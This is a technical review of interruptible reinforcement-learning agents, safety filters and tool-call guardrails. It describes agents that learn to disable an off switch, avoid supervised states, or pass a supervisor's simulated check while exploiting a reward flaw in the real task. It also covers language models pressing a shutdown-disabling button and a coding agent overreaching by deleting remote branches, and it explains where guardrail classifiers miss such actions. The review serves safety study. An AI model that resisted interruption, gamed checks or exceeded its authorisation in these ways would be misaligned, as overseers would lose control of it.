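*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The human only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interventions changed which job it learns to do.

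Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data can introduce a new bias. If a human stops the robot on a shortcut whenever the shortcut is icy, the remaining shortcut trips are all dry, and the robot learns to take the shortcut more often.

An interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's framework has three parts: the probability I(s) that state s calls for one, a policy π_INT that takes over, and the probability θ that the takeover works when the state calls for it. The agent executes action a with probability

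θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s).

A learner is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Such a learner neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Whether a learner comes to avoid being overridden depends on one term in its update. Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value if the agent takes the best next action, even when a supervisor is about to force a different one. SARSA uses r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the agent actually executes, including one the supervisor forces. Interruptions that reduce the return therefore lower SARSA's estimates for the actions that lead to them.

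In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can stay in one room and earn 0.9 per step, or also use a second room and earn 1 per step. In the second room, at least half the time, a supervisor forces the agent to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Using the second room would be worth 2 without interruptions, but is worth at most 1.75 with them. SARSA therefore learns to stay in the first room, while Q-learning keeps using the second even though this earns less.

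SARSA needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. On interrupted steps, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. An agent's resistance to interruption therefore depends on how it learns and does not follow automatically from high intelligence.

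*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapts the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes letting the agent keep earning reward in a simulation while a human controls the real robot, so that it loses no reward when interrupted.

### Four learning objectives

Orseau and Armstrong's supervisor reacts to the situation, whereas a safety filter usually reacts to the proposed action as well. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover both cases by adding a rule to the Markov decision process:

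P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The rule can describe a mask, a human supervisor or a faulty motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who first tests how the agent would behave somewhere else.

Without such a rule, the common ways of defining the best policy all agree. With it, they can give different answers:

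| Objective | What it assumes about the next action | Example | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The best available action | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | The action the policy would choose | Virtual SARSA | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | The action the machine executes | Standard SARSA | Plans around future overrides, ignores the current one |
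| Reward maximisation | Nothing, because it scores whole episodes | Evolution strategies | Adapts fully |

Virtual SARSA closely resembles Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of SARSA. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that receive the most reward.

Standard SARSA may also have no policy to settle on. Suppose a filter replaces action 3 with a bad action, but only when the policy is certain to choose action 3. Otherwise, action 3 has the highest value, so learning makes the policy more likely to choose it. Once the policy is certain to choose it, the filter intervenes and the value of action 3 drops below that of the alternatives. Langlois and Everitt prove that no policy satisfies the objective in an example of this kind.

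### Avoiding supervision and passing the check

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that overrides can create. With an "adversarial state incentive", the agent gets more reward by moving to states where overrides restrict it less, like the robot that prefers the corridor without cameras. With an "adversarial policy incentive", it gets more reward by changing its policy to one that passes the check. Reward maximisation creates both, standard SARSA creates only the state incentive, and the two objectives that ignore overrides create neither.

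Both incentives can be useful. An intervention penalty relies on the policy incentive, since it rewards the agent for proposing actions that pass the check. If the check is accurate, those actions are safe. If it makes errors, the agent may learn to rely on them, as happened with the learned blocker in Road Runner. Similarly, a car that slows down early so that the filter never has to brake hard is moving to states with fewer overrides. This is good if those states are less dangerous, but bad if they have fewer overrides only because the filter checks them less.

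### A test with a supervisor who checks a simulation

In a small test environment that Langlois and Everitt designed, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. In either, it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward that earns 1 point more. The supervisor checks what the policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent receives −3. The simulated task has no such supervision. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

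| Algorithm | Preferred task | Result | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Real | The supervisor stops them | −2.6 |
| Standard SARSA | Simulated | Exploits the flaw unsupervised | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Passes the check, but exploits the flaw in the real task | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the payoffs and a 10% chance that the agent gets the task it didn't choose. An agent that chose the real task and always behaved as intended would average 1.8.

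The two algorithms that ignore overrides earned the least reward because they never learned to stop triggering them. A tie-breaking rule made them start training with the intended behaviour, but they then abandoned it. Langlois and Everitt consider these agents arguably the most preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy earned the most reward, but its behaviour during the check did not reveal what it would do in the real task.

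### The off switch and the whisky

The other two tests come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch environment, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it enters a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. The agent loses only 4 points by taking the detour, while an interrupted agent never reaches the goal, so pressing the button maximises reward, even though the designers want the agent not to press it.

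In the whisky environment, the agent can earn 5 points by drinking from a flask on its way to a 50-point goal. If it drinks, 90% of its subsequent actions are random, and it takes much longer to reach the goal. Here the designers want the agent to walk around the flask to keep control over its own actions.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tasks:

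| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Standard SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly in both tasks. In each, the machine can execute an action other than the one the policy chose, and the learning rule does not distinguish a supervisor's override from self-inflicted damage. Q-learning values each state as if its chosen actions will be carried out from then on. It therefore ignores the chance of being interrupted in the corridor and leaves the switch alone, but it also ignores the whisky's effect on its ability to walk straight to the goal, and drinks it.

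A designer can sometimes avoid this dilemma by recording the two cases differently. If the learning record lists the executed action after a supervisor's override but the chosen action after the whisky, Q-learning ignores the override and learns to avoid the whisky. This requires the designer to know in advance which changes count as supervision. It also works only if the change depends only on the policy's choice in the current state, which rules out supervisors who test the policy in other states.

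Learners may also come to avoid being overridden by safety filters. The remedy described earlier for over-optimistic values is to take the maximum over allowed actions only. With this change, Q-learning's values take future overrides into account, so it loses the indifference to overrides that Orseau and Armstrong proved. If one corridor has fewer blocked actions only because it has fewer cameras, the corrected learner will prefer that corridor.

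Complete indifference to interruption can also be undesirable. If a robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, it should first put down whatever it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Filters that always block

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A filter that always blocks an unsafe action makes this impossible. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by keeping θ, the probability that an interruption works, below 1 and raising it slowly. One schedule that satisfies their proof is

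θ = 1 − c/log t,

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces the failures but also gives the agent fewer chances to try the overridden actions. This might be acceptable for keeping a robot out of the rain, but not for a filter that has to prevent every crash.

If the filter never fails, Q-learning can behave just like SARSA. Suppose the supervisor in the two-room example always forces the action that earns 0, and both actions in the second room lead back to the first. As in the left-right example, the estimate for the action that never runs stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, going to the second room seems to be worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Staying is worth 1.8, so the agent avoids the supervised room. It goes there only if the starting value is above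 1.6. The designer's choice of starting values therefore determines whether the agent avoids supervision, although it would not matter in the long run if the proof applied.

### Neural networks

The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. But Leike and colleagues tested small neural networks on their two environments, and the results mostly fit the theory. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to disable the off switch. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not, as long as it recorded the executed action. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with SARSA's update avoided it. These results are averages that leave out the worst quarter of the training runs.

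Many versions of Q-learning add up the actual rewards from several steps before using an estimate of the rest. When Rainbow used three steps instead of one, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the summed rewards now included the effects of the random actions. The same change could plausibly make it respond to the off switch, but Leike and colleagues don't report that test.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their algorithms to whether each learns on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this doesn't always predict the outcome, since virtual SARSA is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Their own theory doesn't cover every algorithm either. When they tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a task that favoured whichever actions the policy rated least likely, it behaved differently from all the others. Its average reward of −0.54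 was even lower than the −0.46 of the algorithms that ignore overrides. They leave an explanation to future work. This is a significant gap because PPO, which many filter experiments use, is also a policy-gradient method.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a policy with memory to fly simulated drones while a supervisor sometimes took over. On overridden steps, their method gives the policy no credit or blame for the action it proposed. But the network that estimates future reward still learns from what happens during overrides, so in principle the policy could learn to avoid states that lead to them. The experiment doesn't test this, because overrides during training began at random times, wherever the drone was.

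Overrides did cause another problem. In 15% of comparisons, a drone with a standard memory network collided after regaining control but did not collide when it flew the same scenario without an override. Resetting the memory made this worse. The rate was only 4–6% for drones whose networks also received a signal that the supervisor had replaced their last action. A policy can therefore perform better when it receives information about overrides, even if the designer doesn't want it to learn to avoid them.

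### Language models

Two studies from 2026 gave these environments to language models. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, had the models write new rules for themselves after each round of attempts, without retraining them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned only from the reward, it disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky, just as the evolution strategy had. When it also received a warning after each dangerous step, it got both tasks right. The warnings resolved the dilemma because Gallego had already classified pressing the button as dangerous.

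Learning from reward did not create the model's preference for the button, since the model also pressed it when its prompt was fixed and it could not revise its rules. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rarely pressed the button under any condition. The evidence is limited because each method had only three runs of nine episodes.

A model may also leave an off switch alone for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models without telling them the goal or what the symbols on the grid meant. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 for safe performance on the off-switch task, roughly the maximum. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the item up. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models with reinforcement learning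 on four of the environments, but not on the off-switch task, so it is unclear whether training for reward would have taught those models to press the button.

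## How much a filter should block

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that an agent trained and deployed behind the same filter can match the best policy that never fails, provided that the filter blocks only what it has to. Researchers often assume that blocking actions must slow learning and lower the return an agent can finally reach, but Oh and colleagues call the assumption about return a misconception. If the proof's conditions hold, the only remaining concern about learning is how long training takes.

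### The least restrictive filter

Oh and colleagues first state the problem without a filter. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies that have zero probability of ever entering a failure state. Many other methods for safe learning limit failures only on average, which permits an occasional crash.

Let Ω* be the largest maintainable safe set, and let A_safe(s) be the actions that keep the system inside Ω* whatever happens next. A filter f takes a state and a proposed action, and returns the action to execute. It is least restrictive (Oh and colleagues write "perfect") if, in every state s of Ω*:

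1. f(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a.
2. f(s, a) = a for every action a in A_safe(s).

The first condition makes the filter safe, and the second rules out unnecessary interventions. Neither says which safe action should replace an unsafe one.

### Why the best return survives

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The highest value that an agent can reach behind the filter then satisfies

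V(s) = max [r(s, f(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)], over all proposals a,

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. The value of the best safe policy without a filter satisfies

V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)], over the actions a in A_safe(s).

The first condition ensures that the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the second ensures that the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima therefore run over the same executed actions, so the two equations are the same. Such an equation has exactly one solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the best filtered policy and the best safe policy have equal value. Likewise, filtering a policy that is within ε of the best filtered value gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe value.

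At 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, the car may coast or brake but not accelerate. Suppose coasting is worth 8 and braking 3. Proposing to accelerate is then worth 3 if the filter substitutes full braking and 8 if it substitutes coasting. The agent can get 8 either way by proposing to coast, so the choice of substitute cannot lower the best return, though it may affect how soon the agent finds it. A filter that also blocked coasting would break the second condition and lower the best return to 3.

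### What the theorem requires

The filter has to know the largest maintainable safe set, Ω*, exactly, which is rarely possible for a machine with many state variables. A filter that simulates a braking fallback protects some smaller set Ω′. The proof still works with Ω′ in place of Ω*, so the agent can reach the best return available inside Ω′, but that return may be lower than the best in Ω*. If the filter lets the system leave Ω*, as happens when its model of the hazards is wrong, the first condition fails and safety is no longer guaranteed. The theorem does not quantify the harm from blocking too much or too little.

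Every episode must also start in Ω*. Safe resets ensure this in a simulator, as in the drone experiments, but nobody can reset a car on the road if its sensors start working again when it is 9 m from a wall.

The dynamics, the reward and the filter must stay the same while the agent learns. Retraining the filter halfway through changes what each proposal leads to, so the agent has to relearn part of the task. If the filter has a memory, the same proposal in the same state may pass or fail depending on whether the agent or the fallback was in control a moment ago. This happens, for example, when the fallback hands back control only once the car has 1.2 times its stopping distance. The designer can fix this by including the filter's mode in the state that the agent observes.

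The agent must keep the same filter at deployment, even if the replacement would also be least restrictive. Suppose the training filter turns "accelerate" into coasting. A policy that always proposes to accelerate from this state earns 8, which is optimal. If the company then installs a filter that turns "accelerate" into full braking, the same policy earns 3, although both filters are least restrictive and keep the car safe. Removing the filter can be even worse, because the policy may depend on it.

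Finally, the learning algorithm has to converge. The theorem extends an existing convergence guarantee to the filtered problem but does not create one. Tabular Q-learning, for example, converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With a filter, the agent only has to keep proposing every action, provided the learning record stores the proposed actions. When the record stored executed actions instead, the agent in the left-right example ended up earning 1 instead of 5, although its filter blocked nothing unnecessarily. Gradient-based learners may also stall where projection makes the value estimates flat.

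Even when every condition holds, the theorem describes only what training approaches if it continues forever. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work, so a filter could meet the theorem's conditions and still make training too slow to be useful.

### Two simulated driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In the "Goal" task, the car must reach a fixed point inside a walled square without hitting any of four pillars. In "Circle", it earns reward for driving fast around a circle and must not cross the walls. The car receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute Ω* exactly.

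They therefore trained one neural network to act as the fallback and another to estimate how safe each state is. One filter blocks a proposed action when the estimated safety is too low. The other simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and approves it if the car nearly stops without a violation. They trained the driving policies with SAC, the off-policy algorithm from earlier experiments. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation, and CPO, which limits violations on average.

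The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, while the learned one allowed some. On "Goal", both filtered agents finished with about the same return as unfiltered SAC, while CPO needed far more training to catch up. On "Circle", the agent with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than the others, probably because the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car to hit the walls repeatedly, and the filter prevents many of these wasted attempts. The filter probably helps less on "Goal" because many routes there avoid the obstacles anyway.

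The theorem does not predict the filtered agent's advantage on "Circle", because a filter cannot raise the best achievable return. The unfiltered agent could have driven exactly as the filtered one did, so it must have learned a suboptimal policy. When training is limited, a filter may therefore help or hurt more than the theorem predicts.

These comparisons leave out the training of the filters, whose safety networks trained for 2 million simulated steps. The driving policies were compared after 100,000 steps on "Goal" and 150,000 on "Circle", and the violation counts cover only the training of those policies. A designer can avoid training a new filter for each task by reusing one across tasks with the same dynamics and hazards. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the learned filter and reported the one with the highest return and fewest violations. Neither filter was exactly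 least restrictive, so the results show that a good approximation was enough on two tasks where the car can always make itself safe by stopping.

### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide can reach its goal through a doorway 0.9 m wide, for a reward of 10, or around the building, for a reward of 7. A filter that requires 0.1 m of clearance on each side lets the robot through the doorway, because it needs only 0.8 m. If the filter requires 0.2 m on each side, the robot needs 1 m, so the filter blocks the doorway. The robot can then earn at most 7, however long it trains.

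In general, the permanent loss is

V*(s) − V′(s),

where V* is the best value inside the largest maintainable safe set and V′ is the best value inside the set that the filter enforces. The loss can jump. Widening the margin from 0.10 to 0.15 m costs the robot nothing here, but one more millimetre costs it 3.

A strict filter can still be the right choice. If the robot's position estimate is sometimes off by 0.15 m, it may hit the door frame on a fraction p of its trips. If each hit subtracts 200, the doorway is worth 10 − 200p on average, so closing it is better once p exceeds 1.5%. Better sensors would let the designer reduce the margin without accepting this damage, as would a better fallback in filters that simulate one.

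The loss is easy to overlook because the agent's return levels off at 7 and training looks finished. Designers can check for it by training the agent again in simulation with a smaller margin. If the return rises to 10, the filter was limiting the return.

### Choosing a risk threshold

The theorem requires a zero probability of failure. If a tyre can burst at any moment and cause a crash, no state meets that standard, so the maintainable safe set is empty. Designers then have to decide how much risk to allow per action.

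Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software toolkit that makes this limit a setting. From a model of the environment, it calculates

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) p_min(s′),

where p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from the next state s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows only those with the lowest risk.

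They tested the toolkit on small grids, averaging five training runs per setting. In one grid, the agent crosses tiles next to lava and has a 10% chance of slipping. With a shield threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other grid, an opponent tries to catch the agent. With a threshold of zero and the opponent modeled as the worst possible one, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid capture and its reward stayed low. Strict thresholds did no obvious harm in either grid, probably because a safe route to the goal remained open.

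With a threshold of 0.01, the risk over a whole episode can still exceed 1%. The formula assumes the agent acts as safely as possible after the current step, but the agent may take another risky action straight away. If it walks along the edge of the lava for 100 steps, with a 1% risk of falling in at each step, its total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a threshold of 0.001, the total risk over 100 steps is at most about 9.5%.

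How much a filter blocks also depends on its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up risk. If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening at each step whatever the agent does, the risk is about 0.5% over 5 steps and 1.5% over 15. A filter that blocks actions with a risk above 1% would therefore allow every action with a 5-step horizon and block every action with a 15-step horizon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses a limited horizon partly because the probability of a violation is often 1 when there is no limit.

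The same paper also describes a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action.

With δ = 0.5 and risks of 2%, 3% and 10%, the shield allows the first two actions. It always allows at least one action. But if some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with even a slight risk, so a robot that can stand still safely might never move.

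The Snake experiments in that paper did show a drawback of strictness for one agent, which was rewarded mainly for eating apples and got nothing for cutting off its opponent. During training, this agent earned slightly less reward with a shield that blocked moves with more than a 1% collision risk than with one that had a 50% limit. The strict shield kept it away from apples whenever there was slight danger, which gave the opponent time to finish first. Training with either shield still worked better than training without one. In later tests with a 1% shield, the more reckless agents never lost by collision, only when the opponent ate all its apples first.

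A designer who can put a value on the harm can derive the threshold. Let p be the risk of the proposed action, q the risk of the substitute, H the harm of an accident and c the cost of an interruption. Blocking is worthwhile if

(p − q)H > c.

With H = 10,000 and c = 1, if the substitute action is perfectly safe, the filter should block any action with a risk above 0.01%. If the substitute is hard braking, with a 0.05% risk of being hit from behind, the threshold rises to 0.06%.

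### Counting false alarms

A filter that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of safe proposals, it interrupts the agent 36 times an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm every ten hours, the error rate would have to be one in 360,000.

If these 36 interruptions were spread out, the repeated jolts would make a car unpleasant to ride in. Consecutive blocks would instead cause a single stop of 3.6 seconds, perhaps because the camera mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

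Designers can reduce false alarms by having the filter wait for a second failed check before intervening. If errors were independent, only one pair of checks in a million would fail by mistake, or about one every 28 hours. But a persistent shadow would still cause both checks to fail. At 10 m/s, waiting a tenth of a second also adds 1 m of travel before the filter intervenes, so it has to start checking for danger 1 m earlier.

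The share of interventions that are false alarms also depends on the policy. Suppose a filter catches 99% of unsafe proposals and wrongly blocks 0.1% of safe ones. If an untrained policy makes an unsafe proposal one time in ten, about 99% of the interventions are justified. If a skilled policy makes one only one time in ten million, about one intervention in 10,000 is justified. So a filter can be very useful at the start of training, yet most of its interventions can be false alarms by the end, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

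### Aircraft that leave the pilot alone

Fighter pilots are skilled operators who seldom need a filter, and the designers of the US Air Force's Auto GCAS took this into account. Auto GCAS is the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an effort to build open-source versions, ranks the requirements as follows:

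1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The F-16 system uses the same order, so avoiding collisions with the ground comes last. For example, if the software cannot verify the aircraft's orientation sensors, the first rule requires it to switch itself off, because it might otherwise steer the aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

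The ranking makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US aviation regulator, note that civilian pilots often ignore or disable systems that raise too many false alarms. If half the pilots switch off a system that could prevent 99% of crashes, it prevents only about half, far fewer than a system that prevents 90% and stays on.

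The system waits as long as it can before taking control, to avoid interfering. In the 2016 incident, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a warning sounded just above 11,000 feet, but the system did not take control until the aircraft was about 2,000 feet lower. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A system with a stronger recovery manoeuvre can wait longer before it intervenes. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 134 m of height if it can curve upwards at 40 m/s², but 536 m at 10 m/s². The weaker aircraft has to start its recovery about 400 m higher, where its pilot may be flying normally. Small civilian aircraft cannot pull up as hard as fighters, but they can turn quickly, so their systems can choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. LeClair and colleagues report that in early flight tests, having these three escape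 routes reduced the need for a hard pull-up. Their experimental system caused few false alarms in 61 hours of flying, although the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

The VAIL Project reports that for more than eight years after Auto GCAS was introduced, no F-16 fitted with it flew into the ground under control. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy will soon begin fitting the system to two of its jet types.

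Applying this ranking to a reinforcement learning agent would be risky early in training, when many of the actions it proposes are unsafe. The agent also can't turn off a filter that interferes too often, though its owner may be able to.

### One second of suppressed braking

Uber took the fear of false alarms too far in its self-driving test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds:

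| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The software detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 44–45 mph | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
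| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the suppression began, and she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The software was also designed not to brake fully if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

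Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. The car covered about 22 m in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, immediate braking would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 31 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

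Auto GCAS also waits before it acts, but only while its recovery manoeuvre can still succeed. Uber's delay began when the car could no longer stop in time. At 43 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop, even if the brakes reach full force instantly. A one-second delay adds another 19 m, so the software would have had to recognise the danger at least 46 m away. A designer can have the car brake gently while the software verifies a hazard. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second would remove more than a quarter of the car's kinetic energy, and a false alarm would cause only a mild slowdown.

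After the crash, Uber removed the suppression in stages and allowed full braking even when it could only soften a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross. The simulated car started braking more than four seconds before that time and did not hit her.

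## Blocked tool calls in language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing tool calls, which are short structured requests to run a shell command, edit a file, refund an order or send an email. Ordinary software carries out each call and returns the result as text, which the agent reads before writing the next one. A filter, which many developers call a guardrail, decides whether each call may run. Uber's software had barely a second to check whether a hazard was real, but a filter for a language-model agent usually has longer because nothing happens until the call runs.

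### What the filter checks

Some filters compare each call with written rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter whose rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The filter allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no check returns an error. In an online shop, for example, the order must belong to the customer, and the customer must have confirmed the exact exchange. The rules can also refer to earlier events, so the agent may have to look up a booking before cancelling it. Sankar and colleagues prove that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are complete.

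Written rules cannot anticipate every shell command, so developers of coding agents often use a second language model as the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later. Most other calls go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad call. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one flagged:

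| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on a remote server. The test set contained only 52 such actions, so the 17% is about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Deleting a branch is a failure only if somebody wanted to keep it. Filters for cars don't have this problem, because hitting a wall is a failure whatever the passenger asked for.

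### What happens after a block

Unlike a car's safety filter, which has to supply a substitute action, most tool-call filters only block the call. The agent then chooses whether to stop, retry, find another way to do the task or ask a person.

When Claude Code blocks a tool call, it returns the denial as the call's result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to the user, or shuts the agent down if it is running unattended. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar feature in the coding agent Codex, describes a limit of three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. If a review times out, Codex sends the agent a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry, but the reviewing model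 checks it again and may still block it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran without review in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

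Agents do worse when a guard blocks a tool call without giving useful advice. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to book a flight while a guard checked its calls. The guard misapplied a rule about asking for confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, and the agent never booked anything.

Sankar and colleagues measured how explaining denials affected five language models that served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. When the filter named the broken rule and added a hint, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the filter, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

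Anand and colleagues go further and have the filter name an allowed call that would make progress. Their filter counts a call as safe if the agent can still finish the task within the rules afterwards. This resembles the maintainable safe set, but it also requires that the task can still be completed, which physical filters usually don't. The filter therefore blocks the agent from declaring the task done while a required step is outstanding. On tasks from company operations, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 62% to 77%. On retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%. If a model's word probabilities are accessible, the filter can also mask forbidden tool names by setting their probability to zero as the model writes.

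Projection also has an equivalent here, a program by Sankar and colleagues that searches for a small edit that would make a denied call acceptable. Of 1,613 denials, 252 came from a wrong value in the call, and the program found a provably allowed edit for 88 of those 252, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. Another 18 switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card, which the rules allow but the customer might not want. The search ran after the experiment ended, so it is unknown whether the edits would have helped the agents.

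### Recovery instead of refusal

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that guardrails should correct dangerous actions rather than just block them, because refusing can itself be dangerous. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its answer doesn't stop the car. The paper's guardrail borrows from safety filters for physical systems, using a check that looks several steps ahead and a fallback trained together with it.

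Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(s_t)],

the smallest margin that the best possible policy would ever reach. If V is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. In these experiments, z is the text that the agent has read and written. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate this value for each possible action. The action with the highest estimate serves as the fallback.

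The first test of the guard was a simulated driving task, in which a language model reads a description of the road and chooses left, right or straight on. Driving by itself, the guard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 85.2% for a guard with access to the true state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five general-purpose models.

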